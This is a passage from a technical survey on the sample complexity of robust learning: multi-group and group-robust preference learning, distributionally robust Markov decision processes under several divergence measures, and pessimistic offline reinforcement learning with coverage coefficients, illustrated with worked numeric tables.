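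Zhang and colleagues keep all the examples used to fit models and collect more only when some group's weight has doubled. The number of examples kept from each group is proportional to its highest weight so far, so the total depends on the sum of these peaks. This sum could approach k if each group in turn held nearly all the weight, but they prove that it stays within logarithmic factors of 1, because weights rise slowly and the game ends after about log(k)/ε² rounds.

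The algorithm outputs a random choice among many models. Zhang and colleagues prove that requiring a single deterministic model from the class brings the number of labels needed back to dk/ε². Group-robust DPO avoids this problem when policies are log-linear, because its loss is then convex and the learner can average the parameters into a single policy. The bound of Haghtalab and colleagues for convex losses is also a sum rather than a product. The developer must still be able to request comparisons from a chosen group.

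On-demand sampling can request labels in a few waves instead of making a decision after every label. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, study how the number of waves affects the number of labels needed. When some model in the class fits every group perfectly, a single wave needs about dk/ε labels, but three waves need only about (d√k + k)/ε, because a small early wave is enough to learn the easy groups and later waves can focus on the hard ones. When no model is perfect, their method needs (d + k)/ε² labels in about √k waves, up to logarithmic factors.

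### Ten groups, one with 2 per cent of the labels

Suppose a developer's labellers come from ten groups. One supplies 2 per cent of the labels and the others about 11 per cent each. The class of models has d = 50, and the target error is ε = 0.05. The table sets all constants to 1, ignores logarithms, and assumes the hardest case, in which other groups' labels provide no information about the hard group.

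| Aim | How the developer collects labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do well on average | As they arrive | 20,000 |
| Serve the small group | Only from that group | 20,000 |
| Serve the small group | As they arrive | 1,000,000 |
| Serve all ten groups | On demand | 24,000 |
| Serve all ten groups | Equal fixed budgets | 200,000 |
| Serve all ten groups | As they arrive | 1,000,000 |

With 20,000 labels collected as they arrive, only 400 come from the small group. A model that does well on average can be wrong about that group every time, because those errors add only 0.02 to the average error.

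Serving the small group takes 20,000 of its labels under any objective. If the developer can't choose which groups labels come from, getting those 20,000 means collecting a million in total, which gives every other group more than enough. Adding those groups to the objective then requires no extra labels, so the million is due entirely to the scarcity of the small group's labels. If the developer can choose, the worst-case objective raises the total from 20,000 to 24,000. Giving every group an equal budget takes 200,000, because the developer doesn't know in advance which group is hard.

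Different constants could change all these totals. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues use in their proof, the same problem would take about 13 trillion labels at 95 per cent confidence. The table is useful for comparing strategies, but not for estimating how many labels to collect.

Real groups may also need fewer labels. If the model that suits the other nine groups also suits the tenth, the developer only has to confirm this, which takes about 1/ε² = 400 of the small group's labels. The passive dataset of 20,000 labels already contains that many from the group.

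Reweighting a fixed dataset can't replace missing labels. Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm multiplies each gradient from the small group by 50 to offset its small share, but the estimate still uses the same 400 comparisons. This shortage of labels need not harm the other groups, though. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) bounds the excess loss on group i by about 1/n_min + 1/√nᵢ, up to logarithms, where nᵢ is the number of samples from group i and n_min is the smallest nᵢ. By that formula, each larger group's bound is less than half the small group's.

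Experiments on fixed datasets often count draws rather than distinct labelled records. In *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), an algorithm drew hundreds of thousands of samples, more than 60 per cent of them from a group with 186 of the 48,842 records in the Adult dataset, so it must have used the same records many times. Repeated draws can still improve training, but don't always. When Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao resampled high-loss groups instead of reweighting them, worst-group accuracy rose from 42 to 89 per cent on a dataset of celebrity photographs under standard settings, but fell from 78 to 43 per cent on a language dataset with early stopping.

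The worst-off group isn't always the one with the fewest labels. Ramesh and colleagues trained a language model on survey answers from five countries, and it initially performed worst on groups 2 and 5. If the numbering follows their list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 data points, while China had only 309. Their method gave both groups more weight and reduced the largest group loss.

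### When clean labels stop helping

With cleaner labels, a single group can be much cheaper to learn. If some model in the class predicts every label correctly, one group needs about d/ε labels and k groups need about (d + k)/ε. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, ask whether this survives moderate noise. They assume that all groups share one best classifier and that each label disagrees with it with probability at most η, which is below one half. For a fixed η, one group still needs only about d/ε labels. Serving all k groups, however, needs at least the order of

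d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

even if the learner samples on demand and gives each group its own classifier.

Take ten groups, d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and constants of 1. One group alone needs 100,000 labels, and the hoped-for (d + k)/ε would be 101,000. The lower bound is 200,000, while learning the groups separately takes a million. At ε = 0.001, the bound is no better than learning all ten separately, so sharing data saves nothing. (The theorem as stated covers only values of d and 1/ε above 40 million, so these figures merely illustrate the formula.)

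The learner needs extra labels to check how well a candidate classifier does in each group. Suppose noise makes the best classifier wrong on 25 per cent of labels in every group. A candidate might do equally well everywhere, or it might be wrong on 26 per cent in one unknown group. Measuring its error rate precisely enough to detect a gap of ε (here 0.01) takes about 1/ε² labels from a group. The learner could instead compare the candidate with a close approximation of the best classifier on the same labels, so that most of the noise cancels, as in the localisation argument for robust DPO. But finding that approximation takes about d/ε labels from the group. The learner needs the smaller of these two numbers of labels from every group, because the candidate could be failing in any of them.

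Hanashiro and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when η is constant, so this class of problems inherently requires about that many labels. The algorithm learns from a mixture of the remaining groups, removes those that the new classifier serves well, and repeats. The lower bound also applies to a learner that must use one classifier for everyone, since that is a special case, but it is not known whether such a learner can match it.

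The noise condition often fails for preference data because it rules out comparisons that are close to a tie. Without it, a single group may already need d/ε² labels, and the extra k/ε² labels for ten groups are a small addition whenever d is much larger than ten.

Comparing each group's error with the best achievable for that group would stop groups with a lot of internal disagreement from dominating the objective, but this stricter target requires more labels. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that when those best errors are unknown, the lower bound on the number of labels gains a term of k√d/ε.

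### Finding the worst-off group

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) gives a sample-complexity bound for the max-min reward objective. That bound includes an extra term for identifying the worst-off group. When the gap Δ between that group and the others is large, the extra term is proportional to 1/Δ⁴, so halving Δ within that range makes the term sixteen times larger.

A learner can serve the worst-off group without identifying it. If it estimates every group's average reward under every policy to within ε, its estimate of the lowest average for each policy is also within ε. The policy with the highest estimated minimum then has a true minimum within 2ε of the best possible, whatever the gap between groups. When two groups are nearly tied, confusing them does little harm. The learner can therefore avoid the 1/Δ⁴ term when the comparisons are informative enough to estimate all the policies this well.

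## Decision-making when the environment may change

In the problems so far, the policy makes a single choice, but often a choice also affects what happens next. An assistant's reply shapes the user's next question, and this week's treatment limits next week's options. A small error in the estimated probabilities can then cause harm at every step. Whether robustness increases the number of samples needed depends on the distance measure. Learning with total variation sets never requires more samples than ordinary learning and sometimes requires fewer, while learning with χ² sets can require many more.

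### Nature as an opponent

A Markov decision process has S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s earns a known reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and leads to a random next state with distribution P(·|s, a). A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The total discounted reward is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is also roughly how many steps ahead matter. With γ = 0.9, it is 10.

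In a robust Markov decision process, nature may replace each P(·|s, a) with any distribution Q within radius ρ of it. The best value that a policy can guarantee from state s satisfies

V(s) = maximum over a of: r(s, a) + γ · (minimum over Q of the average of V(s′) under Q)

Setting ρ = 0 gives the ordinary problem. The error is the largest gap, over all starting states, between the best guaranteed value and the learned policy's guaranteed value.

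Most of the theory assumes a simulator, which produces a sample next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this removes the need to explore and leaves only the statistical difficulty. The learner draws n next states for each of the SA state-action pairs, replaces P with the observed frequencies, and applies the equation above until V stops changing. Ordinary learning needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples in total for an error of ε. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds of this form that match up to constant factors.

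### The same radius, two different prices

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, compare robust learning with this baseline. For total variation sets they prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors:

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, ρ) · ε²)

When ρ is below 1 − γ, this equals the ordinary requirement. Above that point it falls as the radius grows.

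For χ² sets, with the distance defined as the average of (Q/P − 1)² under P, the 2024 version of their paper proves that a radius of about 1 requires SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples. This is 1/(1 − γ) times the ordinary requirement, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid the increase. At other radii, their upper and lower bounds were far apart. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, quote tighter bounds from the same line of work. These multiply the ordinary requirement by 1 + ρ/(1 − γ) for the lower bound and 1 + max(ρ, √ρ)/(1 − γ) for the upper bound.

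The table gives the number of samples per state-action pair for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward. It sets constants to 1 and ignores logarithms.

| Ambiguity set | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total variation | 1,000 | 200 |
| χ², lower bound | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| χ², upper bound | 4,200 | 8,100 |

These figures compare rates and can't be used as budgets. For example, the figures use a constant of 1, but the constant in the total variation theorem's lower bound is at most 1/90,000.

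The two kinds of radius also measure different things. Every distribution within a χ² radius of 0.5 lies within a total variation distance of about 0.35, so the total variation ball of that size contains the whole χ² ball and more. By the formula, the learner needs only about 280 samples per pair to protect against every shift in the total variation ball, but at least 6,000, over twenty times as many, for the smaller χ² ball.

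### How total variation compresses values

Errors in the estimated transition probabilities matter only as much as the possible next states differ in value. Let R be the gap between the values of the best and worst states. Shi and colleagues show that with n samples of each state-action pair, the noise accumulated over the whole future is at most of order √(R / ((1 − γ)²n)). The learner therefore needs about R/((1 − γ)²ε²) samples of each pair to reach error ε. In an ordinary problem R can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), which gives the standard rate of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

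A total variation adversary makes R smaller. From any state, it can redirect a share ρ of the probability to the worst state. The best state's value is therefore at most

1 + γ · ((1 − ρ) · V_max + ρ · V_min)

Subtracting V_min from both sides, and using the fact that V_min is not negative, gives

R ≤ 1 / (1 − γ + γρ)

With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10 without robustness, 5.3 at ρ = 0.1 and 1.8 at ρ = 0.5. Every state carries the same risk of disaster, so the starting state hardly matters after about 1/ρ steps. Shi and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit of the same kind and use it to derive their upper bound.

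This doesn't contradict Li's theorem that no amount of data is enough for some total variation problems, because that theorem assumes absolute continuity. Here, the adversary can send the process to any state, including states that never follow the chosen action in the data, and the learner can sample the worst state directly to learn its value.

The reduction in samples also depends on measuring error in units of reward. At ρ = 0.5 the values of different states lie within about 2 of each other, compared with 10 in the ordinary problem. If each learner's target error is instead a tenth of its own range, ε is 0.2 for the robust learner and 1 for the ordinary one, and the formulas give 5,000 and 1,000 samples per pair, respectively. Total variation robustness therefore needs fewer samples at a fixed ε partly because it narrows the range of values.

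The comparison covers only discounted rewards. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies total variation sets for the average reward per step, and finds that an additional term involving the radius appears once the target error is small.

### How χ² magnifies rare transitions

Consider a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. If it breaks with probability q at each step, its value is 1/(1 − γ + γq). A total variation adversary adds ρ to q whatever q is, so an error in the estimate of q carries over unchanged. A χ² adversary raises q to

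q + √(ρq(1 − q))

and the square root is very steep near zero, as in the rare-event construction for single decisions.

If γ = 0.9, ρ = 1 and a machine breaks once in 1,000 steps, the worst-case probability of a break is 3.3 per cent per step. With 10,000 samples, the standard error of the machine's estimated value is about 0.03 for the ordinary estimate and about 0.29 for the robust one. The robust learner would need roughly 100 times as many samples to estimate the value as precisely.

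The minimax bounds give a smaller ratio because they compare each learner on its own hardest problem. For the ordinary learner, the hardest machine breaks about 4 per cent of the time, which is often enough to make the estimate noisy but rarely enough that a breakdown cuts off a long future. The robust learner's hardest machines break far less often, because the adversary makes even rare breakdowns matter. The formula gives a ratio of 11 at ρ = 1, and the ratio keeps growing in proportion to the radius.

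### A cost that better analysis removed

For KL sets, some of the published requirements were enormous. An early example is the bound for robust Q-learning proved by Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*. Q-learning keeps one number for each state-action pair, the estimated value of taking that action, and updates it with fresh samples instead of storing a table of transition frequencies. The robust version needs on the order of

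SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ · p⁶ · ρ⁴ · ε²)

samples, where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability.

Dividing the radius by 10 multiplies this requirement by 10,000, even though the robust problem becomes almost identical to the ordinary one. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 10^(-6), Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(ρ/2), implies that the adversary can lower any policy's value by at most about 0.064. A learner could solve the ordinary problem instead and lose no more than that, so the divergence at small radii can't be inherent. Bounds for other methods also diverged as the radius shrank. A table in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) lists such bounds for all four distances the paper considers. The paper's own χ² bound contains a factor of about 41,000 at ρ = 0.01.

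Bias makes this problem difficult for Q-learning. The worst case over a KL ball involves the logarithm of an average, and taking the logarithm of a sample average gives a biased estimate. Q-learning combines many small batches, which reduces noise but not bias. The 2023 method removes the bias by choosing batch sizes at random. It takes the difference between the estimate from a whole batch and the mean of the estimates from its two halves, then divides by the probability of drawing that batch size. Averaged over all possible sizes, these corrections cancel the bias exactly, but the bound on their variability introduces the high powers of 1/p and 1/ρ.

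A year later, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, kept fixed batches and accepted some bias. They proved that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n for batches of size n, with a constant that does not grow as ρ falls. After k updates, the error is at most of order

1/((1 − γ)³k) + 1/(p³(1 − γ)²n) + 1/(p(1 − γ)^(5/2)·√(nk))

The middle term is the bias. Making all three terms smaller than ε requires nk to be about 1/(p³(1 − γ)⁵ε²) samples per pair, which does not depend on ρ. The number of samples needed to control the noise term alone grows only as 1/p², so the 1/p³ dependence comes from the bias.

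Variance reduction, which gives the paper its title, has a smaller effect. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm uses a large batch to calculate an accurate update at a fixed reference estimate. It then uses small batches to measure only how the update changes as the current estimate moves away from the reference. Those changes are small, so they add little noise. This lowers the power of 1/(1 − γ) from 5 to 4, a tenfold reduction at γ = 0.9. The version without variance reduction already had no dependence on ρ.

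The next table shows the requirement per state-action pair for one problem with γ = 0.9, p = 0.01, ρ = 0.0004 and ε = 1, again with constants set to 1.

| Method | Dependence on p and ρ | Samples per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Q-learning, 2023 | p^(-6)ρ^(-4) | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Robust Q-learning, 2024 | p^(-3) | 10¹¹ |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning, 2024 | p^(-3) | 10¹⁰ |
| Estimated transition table, 2026 | negligible at this radius | 2,200 |
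| Ordinary learning | none | 1,000 |

(The Q-learning rows bound the error of the estimated values and the last two bound the policy's shortfall, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.)

The radius in this example is tiny because the 2024 theorems require ρ < p/24. A KL adversary with ρ = 0.0004 can raise a 1 per cent risk only to about 1.3 per cent. The theorems therefore show that a little robustness no longer requires an absurd number of samples, but they don't cover larger amounts of robustness. A simulation in the same paper supports the result for small radii. In a problem with two states and even odds, the number of samples needed for a fixed error rose as ρ fell, then levelled off below about 0.01.

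### The dependence on p that remains

The last KL bound in the table comes from Wang and colleagues (2026), who return to estimating the transition table. They show that when ρ is below both p and (1 − γ)², the requirement has the same order as in ordinary learning, so rare transitions increase it by at most a constant factor.

At larger radii, rare transitions do have a price. For ρ between 1 − γ and log(1/p), the same paper proves that every method needs at least on the order of

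SA · ρ² / (p(1 − γ)²ε²)

samples. With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and p = 1/10,000, this gives 250,000 per pair at ε = 1, compared with 1,000 for ordinary learning. The corresponding upper bound is about 7 million. One power of 1/p is therefore inherent in this range, and the higher powers came from the methods. If p can be arbitrarily small, that single power is enough to produce the exponential requirement for KL balls described earlier, because the rare events that matter at accuracy ε can be exponentially rare in 1/ε.

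The question is still open for radii between the small ones and 1 − γ. The best upper bound in that range contains a factor that grows as p shrinks, which the best lower bound lacks.

Once ρ reaches log(1/p), the adversary can make any possible transition certain, so the policy ignores almost all information about how likely transitions are. The learner only needs to know which ones are possible. About SA/p samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to see every transition at least once, and this number no longer depends on ε.

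### When nature must commit before the action

All the results above use SA-rectangular uncertainty sets, which let an adversary choose the environment's response to each action separately. This can make the adversary unrealistically powerful. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shop deciding how much stock to order. An SA-rectangular adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, even though real customers don't know the size of the order.

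An S-rectangular set limits the total change an adversary can make across all the actions in a state, and the adversary must divide that budget before it sees which action the policy draws. Randomising can therefore reduce the loss in value. Suppose two actions are equally good and equally risky, and the χ² budget is small. The adversary puts the whole budget on one action if the policy always takes it, but does best to split the budget evenly if the policy chooses by coin toss, and the loss is then about 29 per cent smaller.

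Randomised policies make the statistics harder because there are infinitely many of them, and the estimates must be accurate for all of them at once. Earlier bounds paid for this with factors of S²A² or more. The 2025 analysis reduces the requirement to

SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ · p · ε²)

up to logarithms, for KL sets and for the whole Cressie-Read family with k above 1. The bound holds at every radius and does not diverge as ρ shrinks. (The paper's abstract leaves out the factor of 1/p, but the theorems contain it.) In a simulated inventory problem with γ = 0.9 and ρ = 1/6, where the rarest level of demand had probability 0.1, the error fell at about n^(-1/2).

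The linear dependence on SA can't be improved, but the evidence that the dependence on p is necessary is weaker. The only lower bound the paper lists for S-rectangular sets is for χ² and has no factor of 1/p, so it doesn't show that rare transitions must require this many samples when nature commits first.

### Logged decisions when the mix of cases may shift

A simulator can generate outcomes for any case and action, but a log of past decisions contains only the cases that arose and the actions someone took. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, from November 2026, works out how much harder robustness makes learning from such logs when each case ends after one action. The adversary can shift both the mix of contexts and the rewards within each context. The paper measures each shift with optimal transport, which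 works like the Wasserstein distance but lets the modeller choose the cost function. A hospital could, for example, assign a high cost to clinically important changes in a patient's condition.

The learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated reward, a form of sampling pessimism. Its shortfall is at most of order D · C · √(log(|X||A|/δ)/n), where D is the range of rewards, |X| and |A| are the numbers of contexts and actions, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient C contains the price of robustness:

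C = maximum over context mixes P of: the sum over x of (P(x)/√P₀(x)) · (sum over a of π\*(a|x)/√π₀(a|x))

Here P₀ is the mix of contexts in the log, π₀ is the policy that produced the log, and π\* is the best robust policy. A lower bound shows that the dependence on C and the n^(-1/2) rate are both unavoidable. But the constants in the two bounds are so different that the sample sizes they imply differ by a factor of about two million.

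Suppose 5 per cent of logged requests concern medicine, the log contains two possible replies in equal numbers, and the adversary may change the topic of up to 15 per cent of requests. Medicine can then rise to 20 per cent of requests, which raises C from 1.7 to 2.4, so the learner needs twice as much data as it would without the shift. If only one logged request in 10,000 concerned medicine, the same protection would take about 250 times as much. If none did, C would be infinite, because the adversary could still send medical requests and the learner would have no data on how to answer them. The log must therefore include every context, but within each one it need only include the actions that the best policy takes.

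The radius for context shift has no effect on what the learner does if the policy can treat each context independently. Choosing the reply with the highest penalised reward in each context is then best for every mix of contexts, so C describes only how large the loss from a mistake can be. The radius matters when a constraint links the contexts. The paper tests such a case with data from a stroke trial of 19,435 patients, capping the average probability of giving heparin at 30 per cent across four patient groups. In four countries held out from training, the estimated share of patients alive and independent at six months was 43.4 per cent under the robust policy and 36.3 per cent under the same pessimistic method with both radii set to zero. The 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points, so the evidence favours robustness here, but the size of the benefit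 is uncertain.

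## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset: lower confidence bounds and coverage

A learner that has only a fixed record of past decisions can benefit from sampling pessimism even if the environment never changes. When the number of states is moderate, the best pessimistic methods match the lower bounds on how much data any method needs, up to logarithmic factors. The amount of data needed depends mainly on coverage, which is how well the record represents the decisions of the policy the learner has to compete with.

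### One familiar reply and a hundred untested ones

Suppose an assistant has 101 possible replies to a common request, and users either approve of a reply (reward 1) or don't (reward 0). The log contains 1,000 uses of a standard reply, with 600 approvals, and one use of each of 100 experimental replies. The true approval rate is 60 per cent for the standard reply and 30 per cent for each experimental reply.

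About 30 of the experimental replies will be approved on their only trial, so each will have an average of 100 per cent. A greedy learner, which picks the highest average, therefore chooses one of them and falls short by 0.3. More trials of the standard reply would not help, because its average would stay near 60 per cent.

A lower confidence bound (LCB) learner avoids this by penalising replies with few trials. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the penalty

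b(a) = √(log(2A/δ) / 2N(a))

where A is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of times action a appears in the log, and δ is the allowed probability of error. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.064 for the standard reply and 2.04 for each experimental one. The standard reply scores 0.54 and the luckiest experimental reply −1.04, so the LCB learner keeps the standard reply.

The same caution would make the LCB learner miss a good reply that it had barely tried. If users approved of an experimental reply 90 per cent of the time, the learner would reject it after a single trial and switch to it only after about 32.

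The greedy learner can fail even when the dataset is large. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every sample size n ≥ 500, there is a problem in which the best action accounts for at least 91 per cent of the data and the greedy learner's expected shortfall is still close to 0.3. The LCB learner's shortfall in such problems is of order n^(-1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

### Why only the comparison policy's uncertainty matters

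Let r(a) be the true average reward of action a and r̂(a) its average in the log. Suppose the penalties are large enough that r̂(a) is within b(a) of r(a) for every action, which the formula above guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ. If â is the LCB learner's choice and a is any other action, then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a)

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates. The middle step holds because â has the highest penalised average. The shortfall relative to a is therefore at most 2b(a), which does not depend on the uncertainty about â. In the example, the LCB learner can fall short of the standard reply by at most 0.13.

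For a greedy learner, the same steps give a shortfall of at most b(a) + b(â). The second term can be large if â has few trials. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation because the learner's choice and its estimation error depend on the same noisy data.

They extend the inequality to problems with H steps. Their learner works backwards from the last step. At each step h, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a) that exceeds the estimate's likely error. Each estimated value is then a lower bound on what the learned policy achieves from that state.

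Now compare this policy with another policy π. At each step, the learner could have copied π's action, and the penalised estimate for that action is at most 2Γ_h below the true reward plus the learner's estimate of the next state's value. The gap between π's value and the learner's estimate therefore grows by at most 2Γ_h per step. Adding up the steps gives

shortfall relative to π ≤ 2 · (sum over h of the average of Γ_h(s, a) when π makes the decisions)

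Only the states and actions that π reaches appear on the right. The log can be silent about every other decision.

The policy π can be the one that produced the log instead of the best one. The log always covers the policy that produced it, so the bound limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the existing system. This guarantee is useful for safety because it holds even when the log contains little information about the best policy.

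### Measuring coverage with one number

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with the single-policy concentrability coefficient C\*. It is the smallest number for which

(share of decisions (s, a) under the best policy) ≤ C\* · (share of decisions (s, a) in the data)

for every state s and action a. In the example, the standard reply makes up 1,000 of 1,100 records, so C\* = 1.1. The older, uniform version of the coefficient takes the largest value over all policies. A policy that always uses one experimental reply needs a coefficient of 1,100, so the uniform version is 1,000 times as large.

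For a single choice with no context, the LCB learner's shortfall is at most of order √(C\*/N), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of records. When C\* is at least 2, no method can guarantee a better order.

When C\* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data. A learner that knows this can ignore the rewards and pick the most common action, and its expected shortfall then shrinks exponentially with N. With C\* = 1.1 and 20 records, the bound on that shortfall is about 0.00002. This rule fails completely when C\* is above 2, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the LCB penalty is optimal in both ranges. Pessimism therefore does worse here than a learner that knows the data come mostly from an expert.

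### Faster learning from near-expert data

With at least two contexts, the LCB learner no longer has this weakness. For S contexts, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the same order, up to logarithms:

√(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N

The first term comes from contexts in which other actions appear in the log often enough to compete with the best action, and the second from contexts in which the best action never appears. The best actions make up at least 1/C\* of the data, so other actions make up at most 1 − 1/C\* and can be common in only a limited share of contexts. Everywhere else, the best action has far more records and so a much smaller penalty, and the LCB learner picks it no matter how close the rewards are.

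The table sets S = 100 and all constants to 1.

| C\* | Largest possible share of other actions in the data | Shortfall, N = 10,000 | Shortfall, N = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.11 | 0.053 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.042 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.010 | 0.0025 |

Quadrupling the data roughly halves the shortfall in the first row but divides it by four in the last. The 1/N rate in the last row matches that of imitation learning, which copies an expert's choices, but the LCB learner achieves it without knowing whether an expert produced the data. Picking the most common action in each context can do worse when C\* is strictly between 1 and 2. The bad actions may then be concentrated in a few contexts where they outnumber the good ones, and the shortfall can stay at C\* − 1 or more however large the log is.

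The theory of near-expert data is less complete for problems with several steps. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the 1/N rate only when C\* exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/N. When C\* is larger than that but still close to 1, there is a gap between their bounds, because the upper bound contains C\* where the lower bound contains C\* − 1. In these problems, even a large number of records doesn't ensure that the learner picks the best action, because errors in the estimated values of later states can change its choice. They conjecture that the gap is an artifact of their proof, and they close it for one small example with three steps.

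### The optimal rate over many steps

Now let the shortfall ε be measured in total reward over an episode of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The optimal number of logged episodes is of order

H³SC\* / ε²

up to logarithms. Early pessimistic methods needed more, because their penalties were too large. They based the penalty on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the possibility that the value of the next state varies over its whole range, from 0 to about H.

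Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use a penalty of roughly

√(estimated variance / n(s, a)) + H/n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of records of that decision at that step, and the variance is that of the reward plus the next state's value. This helps because the variances can't be large at every step. Along the best policy's path, they add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². If every step had the largest variance that Hoeffding's inequality allows for, the sum would be of order H³. The smaller penalty therefore removes one factor of H from the number of episodes.

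Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a method of this kind achieves the optimal rate at every accuracy. They write the rate as H⁴SC\*/ε² because they count decisions, H per episode. According to their survey of earlier results, a more complicated algorithm reached the optimal rate only after about H⁹SC\* decisions, which is 200 billion when H = 10, S = 100 and C\* = 2.

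For comparison, *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner that collects its own data needs about H³SA/ε² episodes when ε is small, and that this rate is essentially optimal even if the learner knows the rewards in advance. The next table uses H = 10, S = 100, A = 2, C\* = 2 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward), with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

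| Method | Order | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding penalties, data split between steps | H⁵SC\*/ε² | 20,000,000 |
| Hoeffding penalties, all data used at every step | H⁴SC\*/ε² | 2,000,000 |
| Variance-based penalties | H³SC\*/ε² | 200,000 |
| Lower bound for any offline method | H³SC\*/ε² | 200,000 |
| Learner that collects its own data | H³SA/ε² | 200,000 |

The difference between the first and third rows was a cost of the early methods and their proofs. What remains is inherent.

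The same correction worked for discounted rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues had an upper bound of SC\*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) samples and a lower bound of SC\*/((1 − γ)³ε²). They suspected that a variance-based penalty would close the gap, and Li, Shi and colleagues proved that it does. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the upper bound by a factor of 100.

The total can even be too small to estimate the environment accurately. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the optimal sample size can be far below S²A, the number of entries in the table of transition probabilities. With 10,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, C\* = 2 and ε = 1, the formula gives 20 million samples for a table with a billion entries. This is enough because the learner only needs to make good decisions in the states the best policy visits.

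### Coverage is expensive for every method

The number of samples needed for offline learning scales with ε and H as it does for learning with fresh data, but C\* replaces the number of actions A. If states appear in the log as often as the best policy visits them, and the logged actions were chosen uniformly at random, C\* equals A and the two sample requirements match. A log from a good policy can have a lower C\*, in which case offline learning needs fewer samples than learning with fresh data.

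C\* can also be very large. Suppose a conversation has ten steps with two possible replies at each, and one wrong reply makes it fail. If the logged replies were random, only about one episode in 1,024 would contain the right reply at every step, so C\* = 1,024. With two states and ε = 1, the formulas give about 2 million episodes for an offline learner and 4,000 for one that collects its own data. Any offline method needs about 1,000 episodes for the data to include the correct sequence even once. Collecting data from a better policy would reduce this number, but dropping the pessimism would not.

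If the log never contains a decision that the best policy needs, C\* is infinite and some of the shortfall may be permanent. Yin and Wang give the example of a doctor who always uses the same treatment. We can't learn from this doctor's records how well another treatment works, however many records we have. Yin and Wang bound the permanent shortfall by adding up, over the steps, the probability that the best policy has already made a decision missing from the log. If a single-step assistant's logged replies to medical requests were all clarifying questions, the permanent loss can't exceed the share of requests that are medical, because the loss on each request is at most 1.

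A single coefficient can exaggerate the difficulty, since one poorly covered decision determines C\* even if the best policy rarely makes it. Yin and Wang therefore prove a bound that weighs each decision separately. Its main term is

sum over steps and decisions of: (frequency under the best policy) · √(variance / (n · frequency in the data))

where n is the number of episodes. When rewards and transitions are deterministic, the variances are zero and the shortfall falls as 1/n.

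They also prove a lower bound of the same form for any given problem, by comparing it with the hardest similar problem. The lower bound is smaller than the upper one by a factor of √(H/d_min), where d_min is the frequency of the rarest decision that the log covers. With H = 10 and d_min = 0.001, that factor is 100. They attribute the gap to their proof technique, but until someone closes it, the upper bound is known to be only approximately optimal for individual problems.

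### The case against pessimism

Xiao and colleagues dispute that optimality results support pessimism. They fix only how often each action appears in the log, and find that pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules then have the same worst-case rate. An optimistic rule adds the penalty to each average instead of subtracting it, so it favours actions that appear rarely in the log.

This can happen in the assistant example with a second log, in which the best reply has one trial and each of the other 100 replies has 1,000. The approval rates are still 60 per cent for the best reply and 30 per cent for the others. The table gives each rule's expected shortfall.

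| Log | Pessimistic | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
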